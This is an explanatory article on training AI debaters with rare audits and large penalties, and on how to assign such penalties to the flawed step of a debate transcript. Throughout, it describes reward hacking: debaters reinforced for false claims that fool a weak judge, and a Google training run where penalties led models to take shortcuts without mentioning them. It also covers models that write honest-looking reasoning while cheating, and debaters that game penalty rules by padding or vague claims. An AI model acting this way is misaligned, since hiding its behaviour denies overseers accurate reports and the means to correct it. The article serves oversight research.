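# Assigning an audit penalty to the flawed step of an AI debate

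## What is an audit penalty in AI debate, and why must it be assigned to a step?

AI debate is a method for training language models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue against each other in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards whichever model convinces the judge. Training can also include an audit penalty, which is a large deduction of points for a debater whose argument contained a false claim. To find such claims, someone occasionally checks a finished debate thoroughly, since checking every debate this way would take far too much work. The penalty is a single number for the whole text of the debate (the transcript), most of which may have been fine.

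*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper leaves to be tested by experiment. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this but can follow each reply. A debate follows only one line through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints, which keeps it short enough to judge. It also means that the whole conclusion can depend on one false step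 if the opponent misses it.

In recent training work, a weaker language model replaces the human judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google Gemini model to play both debaters on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward instead of a person.) One debater, Alice, writes a solution, the other, Bob, criticizes it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. In a longer version, Alice also writes a rebuttal, which earns the same reward as her opening solution.

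In a longer debate, Alice argues in turns 1, 3 and 5 that an old road bridge is safe to open to heavy lorries, and Bob argues in turns 2, 4 and 6 that it isn't. Alice correctly calculates in turn 1 that the heaviest lorry would put a stress of 240 megapascals on the girders. Bob asks how strong the steel is, and Alice replies in turn 3 that it withstands 355 megapascals. The true figure is 235, so the girders would bend. Bob doesn't notice the error and spends turn 4 on rust. Alice correctly answers in turn 5 that last year's inspection found no serious rust, and Bob closes by pointing out that inspectors can miss things. The judge, who cannot look up the steel's strength, sides with Alice.

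A step is a single claim or inference. The flawed step is the earliest one that is false or does not follow from the steps before it. Here, it is the sentence about the steel in turn 3. Everything else Alice says in support of the bridge is sound.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point the model has a probability for every possible next token, and it draws one. In reinforcement learning the model writes many transcripts, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the choices behind high scores become more probable. The simplest rule for doing this is the policy gradient:

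$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward a model with those weights earns. The symbol ∇_θ means the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest. T is the number of tokens Alice writes in one debate, a_t is the t-th of them, and s_t is all the text before it, including Bob's turns. π(a | s) is the probability the model gives token a after text s, and 𝔼 is an average over many debates.

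The remaining term, A, is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the debate goes after this token than it goes on average from the same point. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, writes it as Q(s, a) − V(s), the expected reward after the model has chosen the token minus the expected reward before it chose.

Training makes a token more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Suppose that when Alice states the strength of the steel in turn 3, she writes the false figure, "355", in 60% of debates and the true figure, "235", in the other 40%, and that each figure is one token. She always wins with the false figure, earning 1, and always loses with the true one, earning 0. The average reward from that point is 0.6, so "355" has an advantage of +0.4 and "235" an advantage of −0.6. Training therefore makes the false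 figure more probable, even if nobody intends it.

In principle every token has its own advantage, which is why A carries the subscript t, but nobody observes these values in practice. The trainer sees one reward for the whole debate and has to work out which of the earlier choices earned it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. A common shortcut is to give every token the same advantage, calculated as the debate's reward minus the average reward of several attempts at the same question. GRPO, a popular training method for language models, works this way. Zhang calls the shortcut crude but serviceable for shorter texts. In long tasks it becomes uninformative, because dozens of correct actions each get the same penalty as the one wrong tool call at turn 3 that came before them. The same problem arises in the bridge debate.

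### Rare audits, large penalties

If Alice can fool the judge, it will sometimes reward false claims, so someone has to check its decisions. In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for a human to judge quickly. They have people design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead.

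Suppose auditors check a random share p of debates and subtract a penalty F from Alice's reward whenever they find a flaw in Alice's argument. Alice then loses an average of pF points per flawed debate. With p = 1% and F = 100, the average loss is 1 point, equal to the difference in reward between winning none of the judge's votes and winning all of them. A false claim therefore gains Alice nothing on average, provided the auditors never miss a flaw. If they catch only half of the flaws, F has to be 200.

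This is an old idea from the economics of crime. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and the severity of punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, carry the argument over to a pair of models, a solver that writes answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. In their analysis training favours good behaviour when

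$$p\,(r_A - r_M) - \Omega > 0$$

where p is the chance of an audit, r with the subscript A is the reward for an answer that passes its audit or escapes one, r with the subscript M is the reward after an audit exposes a bad answer, and Ω is whatever the solver gains by misbehaving. The difference between the two rewards is F. With the numbers of the bridge example the left side is 1 − Ω, so the scheme deters any misstatement that gains Alice less than a point.

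Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal raises the probability of a behaviour. Alice need not know that audits exist or calculate any risk. Out of a hundred debates that Alice wins with a flawed argument, ninety-nine push Alice's weights towards that argument and one pushes them away about a hundred times as hard.

The comparison with human offenders fails here because a driver who gets a speeding ticket knows that it was for speeding and doesn't stop using the indicators, whereas Alice gets a single reward of 1 − 100 = −99 for the whole transcript. If the trainer uses the common shortcut, that number (less the average) multiplies every term in the sum, including those for the false "355", the correct stress calculation in turn 1 and the correct report of the inspection in turn 5. This is a whole-transcript penalty, which doesn't distinguish the misstatement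 from the rest. The deterrence argument gives the right average penalty for a flawed debate, but to discourage the flawed claim in particular, someone or something has to assign the penalty to turn 3.

The size of the penalty makes this more pressing. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model against a cheap automatic grader and audited a random share of its answers with a better grader. An audited answer received the better grader's score, minus a fine proportional to any amount by which the cheap grader's score exceeded it beyond a set tolerance. The experiments varied the audit rate p and the fine multiplier F while keeping pF at 1. Judges preferred the final model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with 2% audits and F = 50, and 71.4% with 20% audits and F = 5. Becker's arithmetic, which implies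 that combinations with the same pF should deter equally, therefore did not hold up in training.

Wang and colleagues think noise is part of the reason. The most negative advantage was −28.7 under the rare fines, −7.5 under the frequent ones and −1.3 without audits, and a few fined answers dominated each update. Frequent audits could also have helped by feeding more of the better grades into training, but auditing 5% of answers without a fine reached only 68.0%, which suggests that the fines accounted for most of the effect.

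An audit rate of 1% with a penalty of 100 is harsher than anything in that experiment. Each of its training steps used 512 answers, of which a 1% audit would check about five. If one answer in ten were flawed, a penalty would occur in roughly every second training step and outweigh everything else the model could have learned from that step. Auditing more often with smaller penalties looks like the better policy where audits take little effort, but thoroughly checking a long technical debate takes a lot. If the penalties have to be rare and very large, it matters a great deal which words they apply to.

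### What the auditor can report

The options for placing the penalty depend on what the audit reveals. The least informative audit gives only a verdict on whether Alice's argument contains a flaw. If engineers drive a test load onto the bridge and a girder bends, they learn that the argument went wrong somewhere, but not whether the flaw was in turn 3. An answer key in mathematics gives the same kind of information, or somewhat less, since a model can reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, as Kenton and colleagues note. With only a verdict, the trainer can impose the whole-transcript penalty or try return decomposition, which trains a separate model to predict the final reward and uses its predictions to divide the penalty among the steps. The trainer can also collect many verdicts and look for claims that recur in the failed transcripts, though this is slow at one audit per hundred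 debates.

An auditor who reads the argument line by line may also be able to locate the flaw in turn 3, in the sentence about the steel. This gives the trainer a step label, which records whether a particular step is correct. The trainer can then give each turn its own reward and penalise either turn 3 alone or turn 3 and whatever Alice says after it. With enough step labels, the trainer can also build a process reward model, which scores every step of an argument, and run it on the 99% of debates that nobody audits.

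A written explanation, such as "the mill certificate gives 235 megapascals and Alice gave 355", is better still because it includes the correction as well as the location. The trainer can put the true figure into turn 3, continue the debate from there, and compare the two outcomes. People can also use the explanation to search for the same mistake in other transcripts. A second auditor can check the explanation, whereas a bare "turn 3" gives them little to check.

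An auditor who judges an argument to be wrong cannot always find the flawed step, even by being more diligent. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither debater can identify the flawed step.

### What experiments exist

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains debaters with rare audits and large penalties, let alone one that compares ways of assigning the penalty to a step. In its list of future work, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) suggested that a judge might warn debaters that lies and mistakes will draw the maximum penalty. It also proposed using a predicted outcome as a reward at each turn. Debate training since then has taken other approaches. The survey of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their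 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) mentions self-play training and reinforcement learning with a weaker judge, and lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a false claim hurt Alice's score only through the votes it lost, and the only penalties were for form. A debater lost points in proportion to the words over the limit, and a response without the required format scored −1.

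A handful of studies from 2026 used audits in training outside debate. One is the experiment on fines. In another, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor together on programming problems, with rewards that changed as training went on, and cut the solver's hallucinations by as much as 52%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used a toy task in which a model rewrites a string of digits and a checker looks only at the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the wrong beginning and the right ending, so a copied hint passed the check. Auditing all, half or a quarter of the accepted answers made correct answers more common and copied ones rarer. Even a quarter is twenty-five times the audit rate in the bridge example. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) is about how to allocate a limited number of audits. One of the designs it analyses divides each correction by the probability of the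 audit, so that the average correction equals what it would be if every answer were audited. At a rate of 1%, this turns a correction of one point into one of a hundred points, the same F as before.

These studies audit whole answers, so they are relevant to how often to audit and how large the penalty should be. They don't address which part of an answer should receive the penalty.

The evidence on that question comes mostly from mathematical reasoning and from agents that use tools such as web search. Of the 56 core methods for credit assignment in Zhang's survey, 21 concern reasoning, 31 concern agents or a mixture, and 4 concern several agents at once. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes research agents that search and read over many rounds, and whose reward often comes only from comparing the final answer with a reference.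 This resembles debate in that a long transcript receives a single score at the end. But a search engine does not argue against the agent, whereas in a debate Bob's turn 4 depends on what Alice said in turn 3, and Alice's turn 5 depends on both. Among the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, only 7 proposed a mechanism to deal with one agent's action changing another's.

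## What does a penalty on the whole transcript teach a model?

Suppose the auditors pick the bridge debate, find the false figure for the steel and deduct 100 points. With the common shortcut, every word Alice wrote gets the same strongly negative advantage, say −100 for round numbers. Its effect on a word depends on how likely the word was. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If each choice had logits of its own, one training step would change them by

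$$\Delta z(c) = \eta A\,\big[\mathbf{1}(c=a) - \pi(c)\big]$$

where z(c) is the logit of a candidate token c, π(c) is its probability, a is the token Alice wrote, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The term 1(c = a) equals 1 for the token she wrote and 0 for all the others.

Alice wrote the false "355" with a probability of 0.6, so the penalty lowers its logit by 40η. She wrote the correct stress of "240" in turn 1 with a probability of, say, 0.9, so that logit falls by 10η. Now suppose she was equally likely to open with "Let's calculate the load", as she did, or with "Engineers designed this bridge", which would have led to a much more general argument. The logit of "Let's" falls by 50η. The penalty discourages showing a calculation more than it discourages the false figure, only because the model gave "Let's" a lower probability than "355".

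The other candidates gain the probability that the written token loses, and the most likely of them gains the most. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls a counterintuitive result of applying negative updates badly the "squeezing effect". Moving probability away from "355" helps in turn 3, because the main alternative is the true figure. In turn 1, every alternative to "240" is a wrong number, so a penalty for one false claim makes a correct calculation slightly more likely to come out wrong. Because the choices in a real model share weights, each change also carries over to similar wording in other debates.

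Because the trainer subtracts the group's average reward, a penalty on one debate also changes the advantages of the others. Say Alice makes eight attempts at the question. Five use the false figure and win, earning 1 each, and three use the true figure and lose, earning 0. The auditors check one of the five and reduce its reward to −99. The average of the eight is now −11.9, so the audited debate has an advantage of −87.1. The three honest debates get +11.9 each, and the four unaudited debates that used the false figure get +12.9 each. Summed over the group, the advantages still favor the true figure over the false one. But the audit of one debate has also led training to reinforce everything else in the other seven.

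### Why more debates would cancel the blame

These stray pushes cancel out over enough debates. Suppose Alice writes "girders" in 90% of debates and "beams" in 10%, and the choice is unrelated to whether her argument contains a flaw. Of every ten penalties, about nine go to debates with "girders", and each lowers the logit of that word by 10η. The tenth goes to a debate with "beams" and raises the logit of "girders" by 90η. The changes sum to zero, which is the true advantage of a choice that makes no difference. The logit of a correct calculation rises on balance, because debates with a wrong number in its place are penalized more often.

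But the balance depends on the tenth penalty. If 1% of debates are audited and one in ten is flawed, ten penalties take ten thousand debates, or about twenty training steps of the size Wang and colleagues used. By then the earlier penalties have changed the model that the tenth was supposed to correct.

The same arithmetic limits what the trainer can learn about anything broader than a word. An estimate of the average penalty for a way of arguing, based on n penalties, has a typical error of about 1/√n of its value. With one penalty, the error is as large as the value itself. Reducing it to 10% takes a hundred penalties, or 100,000 debates. If auditors checked every debate and deducted one point per flawed debate, 1,000 debates would give the same accuracy. The average penalty is the same in both cases, but rare audits require a hundred times as many debates to estimate it equally well.

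### Two styles of argument

Some of the pressure on Alice's manner of arguing would remain even with unlimited debates. Suppose she can defend the bridge in two styles. In the detailed style D she makes ten specific claims, each of which is false 2% of the time. In the sweeping style S she makes a single claim, which is false 5% of the time. Claim for claim, D is the more reliable. But if the errors are independent, the chance that a debate in style D contains at least one is

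$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 0.183$$

against 0.05 for style S. With 1% audits and a penalty of 100, the expected penalty equals the chance of a flaw, so D costs Alice 0.183 points per debate and S costs 0.05. If the judge finds both styles equally convincing, training moves away from D. To hold its own, D would have to earn 0.133 points more per debate from the judge.

This holds only on average. In 1,000 debates split evenly between the styles, auditors would impose an average of about 0.9 penalties on D and 0.25 on S. In almost a third of such batches they would impose none. Each penalty has roughly a one in five chance of falling on S, and a single audit that penalises S can move training towards D for a time.

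Style avoidance has two causes here. The first is misplaced blame. A penalty for one false claim also applies to the words that opened the argument, and in a small sample either style may be penalised by chance. More debates or a better method of credit assignment would reduce this. The second is an incentive built into the objective. D earns less than S under this penalty rule, so the words that open a debate in style D have a true advantage of −0.067 when Alice uses both styles equally often. A perfect method of credit assignment would give that number, and any method that divides each penalty among the steps while preserving the total leaves the incentive in place. The trainer could relieve the pressure on D by applying the penalty only to the false claim and not to the opening words, but this would change what training optimises rather than estimate credit more accurately.

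Whether this incentive is bad depends on the argument. If the conclusion that the bridge is safe depends on all ten claims being true, a debate in style D is unsound 18.3% of the time, and there is some reason to prefer S. If the ten claims support the conclusion separately, one false claim may hardly matter. Detail is also useful in a debate in a way the audit doesn't measure. Bob can look up "355 megapascals", but "the designers allowed a generous margin" gives him little to attack and the judge little to decide. A penalty that pushes Alice towards sweeping claims would make the debate a weaker check, even though the auditors would find fewer flaws.

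A rule from evolutionary biology describes how a style can decline when nothing in the reward refers to it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for reinforcement learning:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

T is the average level of some trait in the model's output, such as the share of debates in style D. The score s measures how much of the trait an output has, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The step changes T by the covariance of s and ω, which is positive when outputs with the trait gain more probability than the rest and negative when they gain less. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits under natural selection. The full version has a second term for traits whose score changes as the model changes, but that term is zero for anything one can read off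 the text. In a batch with only one penalty, every trait of the penalised transcript that other transcripts lack tends to have a negative covariance, whether it is the level of detail or the choice of "girders".

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, with half a billion parameters, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from another person, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test, while the models trained with less accurate hints ignored them. The equation accounted for the change to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means following every hint. The experiment used ordinary rewards, but the equation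 applies equally to penalties. In a simulation from the same paper, traits that had no effect on the reward became rarer if they tended to accompany poor answers, and the same would happen to D.

The Price equation explains a change between two training steps but does not predict where a run will end up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common.

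### Charging by the claim

The trainer can reverse the incentive by having the auditors deduct 100 times the share of Alice's claims that are false, instead of 100 points for any flawed debate. The expected penalty is then 0.02 for D and 0.05 for S, so training favours D. This works because the penalty is divided by the number of claims. If the auditors deducted 100 points for each false claim, D would do even worse than under the original rule.

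| Penalty for an audited debate | Expected cost of D | Expected cost of S |
|---|---|---|
| 100 if any claim is false | 0.183 | 0.05 |
| 100 for each false claim | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 100 times the share of claims that are false | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The same, after Alice adds nine truisms to S | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The last row shows how to game the new rule. Alice can surround her one risky claim with nine remarks that nobody could dispute, such as that lorries are heavy and girders carry loads. If the risky claim is false, it is now only one claim in ten, so the penalty drops from 100 to 10. She can also pack several doubtful assertions into one sentence, which the auditor may count as a single claim. Alice doesn't need to plan any of this, because training makes padding more common if padded debates happen to lose fewer points.

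Auditors could respond by counting only the claims on which the conclusion depends. They would then have to decide which claims those are, and where one claim ends and the next begins, which is much of the work of locating the flaw. The rule also makes each audit longer, because an auditor who reports a share has to check every claim, while one who only has to say whether a debate is flawed can stop at the first false claim.

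### Correct work in failed answers

Experiments on mathematics show misplaced blame in real models. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had small language models answer each question eight times and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update to the original model and measured how much likelier the correct answers became. Although the update rewards correct answers, their probability barely rose for many questions, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell for a sizeable share of them. When the researchers set all negative advantages to zero, so that the wrong answers had no influence, many of the gains were several times larger.

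They call this lazy likelihood displacement. It was worst for questions where a wrong answer was nearly right, or where the model had found the right answer but written it in the wrong format. Their theorem explains why. The harm that penalising token k′ of a wrong answer does to the correct answers grows with

$$s(k') = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k},\, h_{k'}\rangle$$

where i runs over the correct answers and k over the tokens in each. The vector h is the model's internal representation of the text leading up to a token, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations are alike. The weight α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two places. So penalising a passage does the most damage when a correct answer contains a passage like it. The proof considers only the last layer of the network and treats its representations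 as free to vary, which is a considerable simplification. Still, when the researchers ranked questions by a score that combines these sums, the top ten included five or six of the ten worst-affected questions, depending on the model. A random ranking would have found about two.

One of their examples asks how many odd primes there are below 30. The correct answer is nine. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly but makes its mistake in the next step, where the list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight. The words that score highest on the measure include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct method. A uniform penalty discourages that method as well as the mistake.

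Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty on high-scoring tokens and left it unchanged on the rest. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from those tokens made the correct answers more likely than ordinary GRPO did, and removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less. After full training, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.1% to 41.9% for one model, from 27.0% to 28.5% for another and from 33.9% to 36.3% for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. The selective penalty did better in all five comparisons, but the gains were small. One of the benchmarks, the AIME competition of 2024, has only 30 problems, and a single extra solution there accounts for most of the first model's gain.

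Penalties can also help. When the same researchers trained the first of these models without negative advantages, its average was 1.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary GRPO. That difference also depends on a handful of problems, but it is plausible because a model can learn from wrong answers what to avoid. The case for keeping penalties is stronger in the bridge debate, where the judge rewards "355" and only the audit penalty counteracts that reward.

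The selective penalty would be hard to use with rare audits. It requires known correct answers to the same question, and at an audit rate of 1%, hardly any of Alice's other seven attempts would have been audited. Four of them contain "355", so if the trainer assumed that all seven were sound, the method might well protect the false figure as part of a correct argument.

Over a long training run the damage can build up. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with the help of a search engine. Each model wrote a query, read the results and either searched again or answered, and training again used GRPO. In a typical run, the probability of correct responses stayed flat until about step 60 and then declined slowly until about step 120, while the reward kept rising. Then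 the probability dropped sharply, the updates became enormous and training collapsed. All four models collapsed within 300 steps.

The probability of the first search query fell faster than that of the second action. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a query that retrieved the same documents as the first query of a correct answer. The model had started well and made its mistake later, like Alice after her stress calculation, but the penalty also applied to the good first query. As the model became less confident, the wrong answers weighed more heavily in each update, which lowered its confidence further, and eventually the models produced random text.

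The remedy in that study keeps the penalties and adds a term to the training loss whenever an update lowers the total probability of an action in a response that had earned a zero or positive advantage. The term applies only to the tokens responsible. When it was strong enough, it prevented the collapse. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy reached 48.0%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary GRPO at its best point before the collapse. By the end, ordinary GRPO would have scored close to zero. PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate the expected reward at each point, stays comparatively stable on such tasks, which fits the idea that the shared advantage is part of the problem.

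The penalties in both sets of experiments were mild compared with those in an audit scheme. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With eight attempts, no advantage can then fall below −√7, or about −2.65, however large the penalty. If the other seven attempts all earned the same reward, a penalty of 100 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The division keeps the updates small, but it also removes the deterrent effect of a larger penalty. To restore that effect, the trainer has to drop the division and train on advantages near −100. Models collapsed under much milder conditions, though nobody knows how quickly a debater would deteriorate under these.

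### When only the wording changes

A penalty may also remove the signs of an offence without stopping the offence. This happened by accident at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the reasoning that a model writes before its answer (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

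Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, those the model didn't mention became about four times as frequent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty is why the model left shortcuts unmentioned.

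Google's model could avoid part of the penalty by keeping quiet, whereas in an audited debate, an auditor who looks up the strength of the steel will catch "355" however Alice phrases it. But auditors can penalise only the flaws they find, and a vague falsehood is harder to find than a specific one. Suppose they catch every false claim in style D and one in five in style S. Even under the rule that bases the penalty on the share of false claims, the penalty is then 0.01 for S and 0.02 for D. The sweeping style has the advantage again, so Alice would learn to write "the steel is comfortably strong enough".

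*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar mismatch between what models write and what they do, under a different kind of penalty. The experiments used openly available models that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common method that penalizes a model for drifting from its original word probabilities. Those models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This is weaker evidence about audits than the Google run, because the KL penalty applies to all the text and doesn't punish cheating. It does show that a model can respond to pressure on its text by keeping the text acceptable while still cheating.

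There is little evidence that penalties also teach models to hedge and refuse needlessly, though they plausibly could, since a model that commits itself to nothing can't be caught in an error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of the safety-relevant properties it examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and not from reinforcement learning. An overcautious model may have learned caution from its examples.

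A trainer can check for style avoidance in debate by counting claims as well as flaws. If Alice moved entirely from style D to style S, the share of flawed debates would fall from 18.3% to 5%. The audits would seem to be working, even though the share of her claims that are false would rise from 2% to 5%.

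## Do separate rewards for each turn put the blame in the right place?

The trainer needs a separate reward for each turn to avoid penalizing Alice's correct ones. A model or a rule can score every turn, which takes little computation but depends on the scorer's accuracy. Alternatively, the trainer can go back to the start of a turn, have Alice write it several more times, and compare how the debates end. This measures what the turn changed, but someone has to judge the end of every replay.

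### Scoring each turn

The simplest scorer is a fixed rule. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer trivia questions in two turns, a Wikipedia search and then an answer. The first turn earned points for a working search and for what it found. With their method, MT-GRPO, which kept these points separate from the reward for the answer, the trained model's answers matched the reference exactly 50.1% of the time. When they combined the points and the answer reward into one total for the whole run, the figure was 33.5%. With a reward for the outcome alone, the model ended up making no successful searches and giving no correct answers.

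No such rule can check turn 3 of the bridge debate. A judge model could score the turn, but this judge cannot look up the strength of the steel. It would give the false figure a good mark for the same reason it sided with Alice at the end.

The trainer can instead learn the scores from outcomes, with a value model that reads the debate up to some point and predicts the final reward. (Researchers usually call it a critic, but it has nothing to do with Bob's criticism.) Turn-PPO, a version of PPO for tasks with several turns, makes one prediction per turn and calculates

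$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} - V_k, \qquad A_k = \delta_k + \gamma\lambda A_{k+1}$$

Vₖ is the prediction just before Alice's k-th turn, and r is the reward for that turn, which is zero until the last one. The difference δ measures how much the turn changed the expected reward. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each later change also counts towards earlier turns.

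Suppose for the moment that auditors check every debate, and leave the judge's votes aside, so that a flawed debate earns −100 and a sound one 0. Alice writes the false figure 60% of the time and makes no other mistakes. A perfect value model then predicts −60 before turn 1, −60 before turn 3 and, once she has written "355", −100 before turn 5. Without discounting, her turns get these advantages:

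| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advantage for the whole transcript | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Perfect predictions, λ = 0 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Perfect predictions, λ = 0.95 | −38 | −40 | 0 |
| Perfect predictions, λ = 0, only 1% of debates audited | 0 | −0.4 | −99 |

With λ at 0, all the blame falls on turn 3. With λ at 0.95, the correct stress calculation in turn 1 still gets nearly as much blame as the false figure. The calculation gets +57 in the debates where Alice then writes the true figure, so the error averages out only over many debates. Trainers accept this because real predictions are often wrong, and a high λ lets the actual outcome correct them.

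The last row has a problem when audits are rare. If auditors check 1% of debates, the right prediction before turn 5 is only −1, because an audit will probably not happen. When one does, the result is 99 points worse than predicted, and that loss falls on turn 5, where Alice correctly reports the inspection. Turn 3 loses 0.4 points in every flawed debate, audited or not, which adds up to the correct total of 40 over a hundred of them. The trainer can remove the −99 by replacing the actual penalty with its predicted average. But then the audits train only the value model, and Alice can learn from them only what the value model has already learned.

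Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine predictions for turns with predictions for tokens. Their value model makes one prediction before each turn and another before each token. The method calculates advantages from both series and adds them as follows:

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\right)$$

Here j indexes the tokens within turn k, the bar denotes the average over that turn, and α sets the strength of the second term. Because of the subtraction, the second term can shift blame between tokens in the turn but cannot change the turn's average.

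The researchers tested VETTA on simulated household chores, online shopping, science tasks and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The Sokoban comparison is clean because they trained all the methods themselves. When the main reward came only for solving the puzzle, GRPO solved 28.7% of the puzzles, Turn-PPO 78.1% and VETTA 84.9%. PPO with token-level predictions solved only 35.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from treating each turn as a unit. GRPO rose to 60.9% when the game also rewarded partial progress. Assigning credit by turn therefore helped most when rewards were sparse, as they are with audits.

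On the shopping task, the agent trained with the combined advantage succeeded in 72.8% of attempts. Success fell to 59.8% with only the turn part, and to 55.0% when the token part was added without subtracting its average. The paper's error margins cover repeated sampling from a finished model, not repeated training, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. All these agents received a result after every attempt, whereas Alice's value model would receive an audit result after one debate in a hundred.

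A value model can also have information that the agent lacks. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to write code and design web pages with a simulated human partner over up to ten rounds. The model that scored each turn could read the reference solution, which was hidden from the agent. Success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than with other multi-turn training methods. In the bridge debate, the value model could read the auditor's report, which gives the true strength of the steel. This is a promising use of a report, but 99% of debates have no report.

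Some turn-level rewards don't distinguish the flawed turn of a failed run from the other turns. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each turn of a model that reads a long document in pieces, then multiplies the score by 1 if the final answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong. Every turn of a failed run therefore gets zero, although the turns of a successful run get different rewards.

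### Replaying the debate from one turn

To know what turn 3 contributed, the trainer would have to know how the debate would have ended with a different turn 3. Zhang defines this as a contrast, which in simplified notation is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q}\big[\,R(a) - R(a')\;\big|\;z,\rho\,\big]$$

Here, a is what Alice wrote in turn 3, and a′ is an alternative drawn from a chosen distribution q. R(a) and R(a′) are the debate's rewards when turn 3 is a and when it is a′. The symbol z stands for everything before the turn that could affect the result, and ρ stands for the rules under which the debate continues, including who writes the later turns and who grades them.

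The answer depends on which alternatives "355" is compared with. If they are drawn from what Alice tends to write, the contrast for "355" is −100 − (−60) = −40, the same as the advantage in the table. If the alternative is always the true figure, the contrast is −100.

Zhang shows that the average of such differences is an unbiased estimate if both versions start from the same restored state, are possible there, and continue under the same rules. Comparing finished debates that merely look alike requires stronger assumptions, namely that nothing hidden influences both Alice's choice and the result, and that each choice had some chance of occurring. In Zhang's counterexample, an action always copies a hidden coin flip and every recorded run earns a reward of 1. These records are consistent with the action raising the average reward by half a point, but also with the action lowering it by half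 a point.

Debaters can have hidden states too. If Bob makes private notes before turn 2 and uses them in turn 4, a replay from turn 3 has to restore the notes as well as the transcript. Feeding a model the same text again can also give slightly different results from letting it continue without interruption. Zhang recommends measuring this noise by repeating replays that should be identical.

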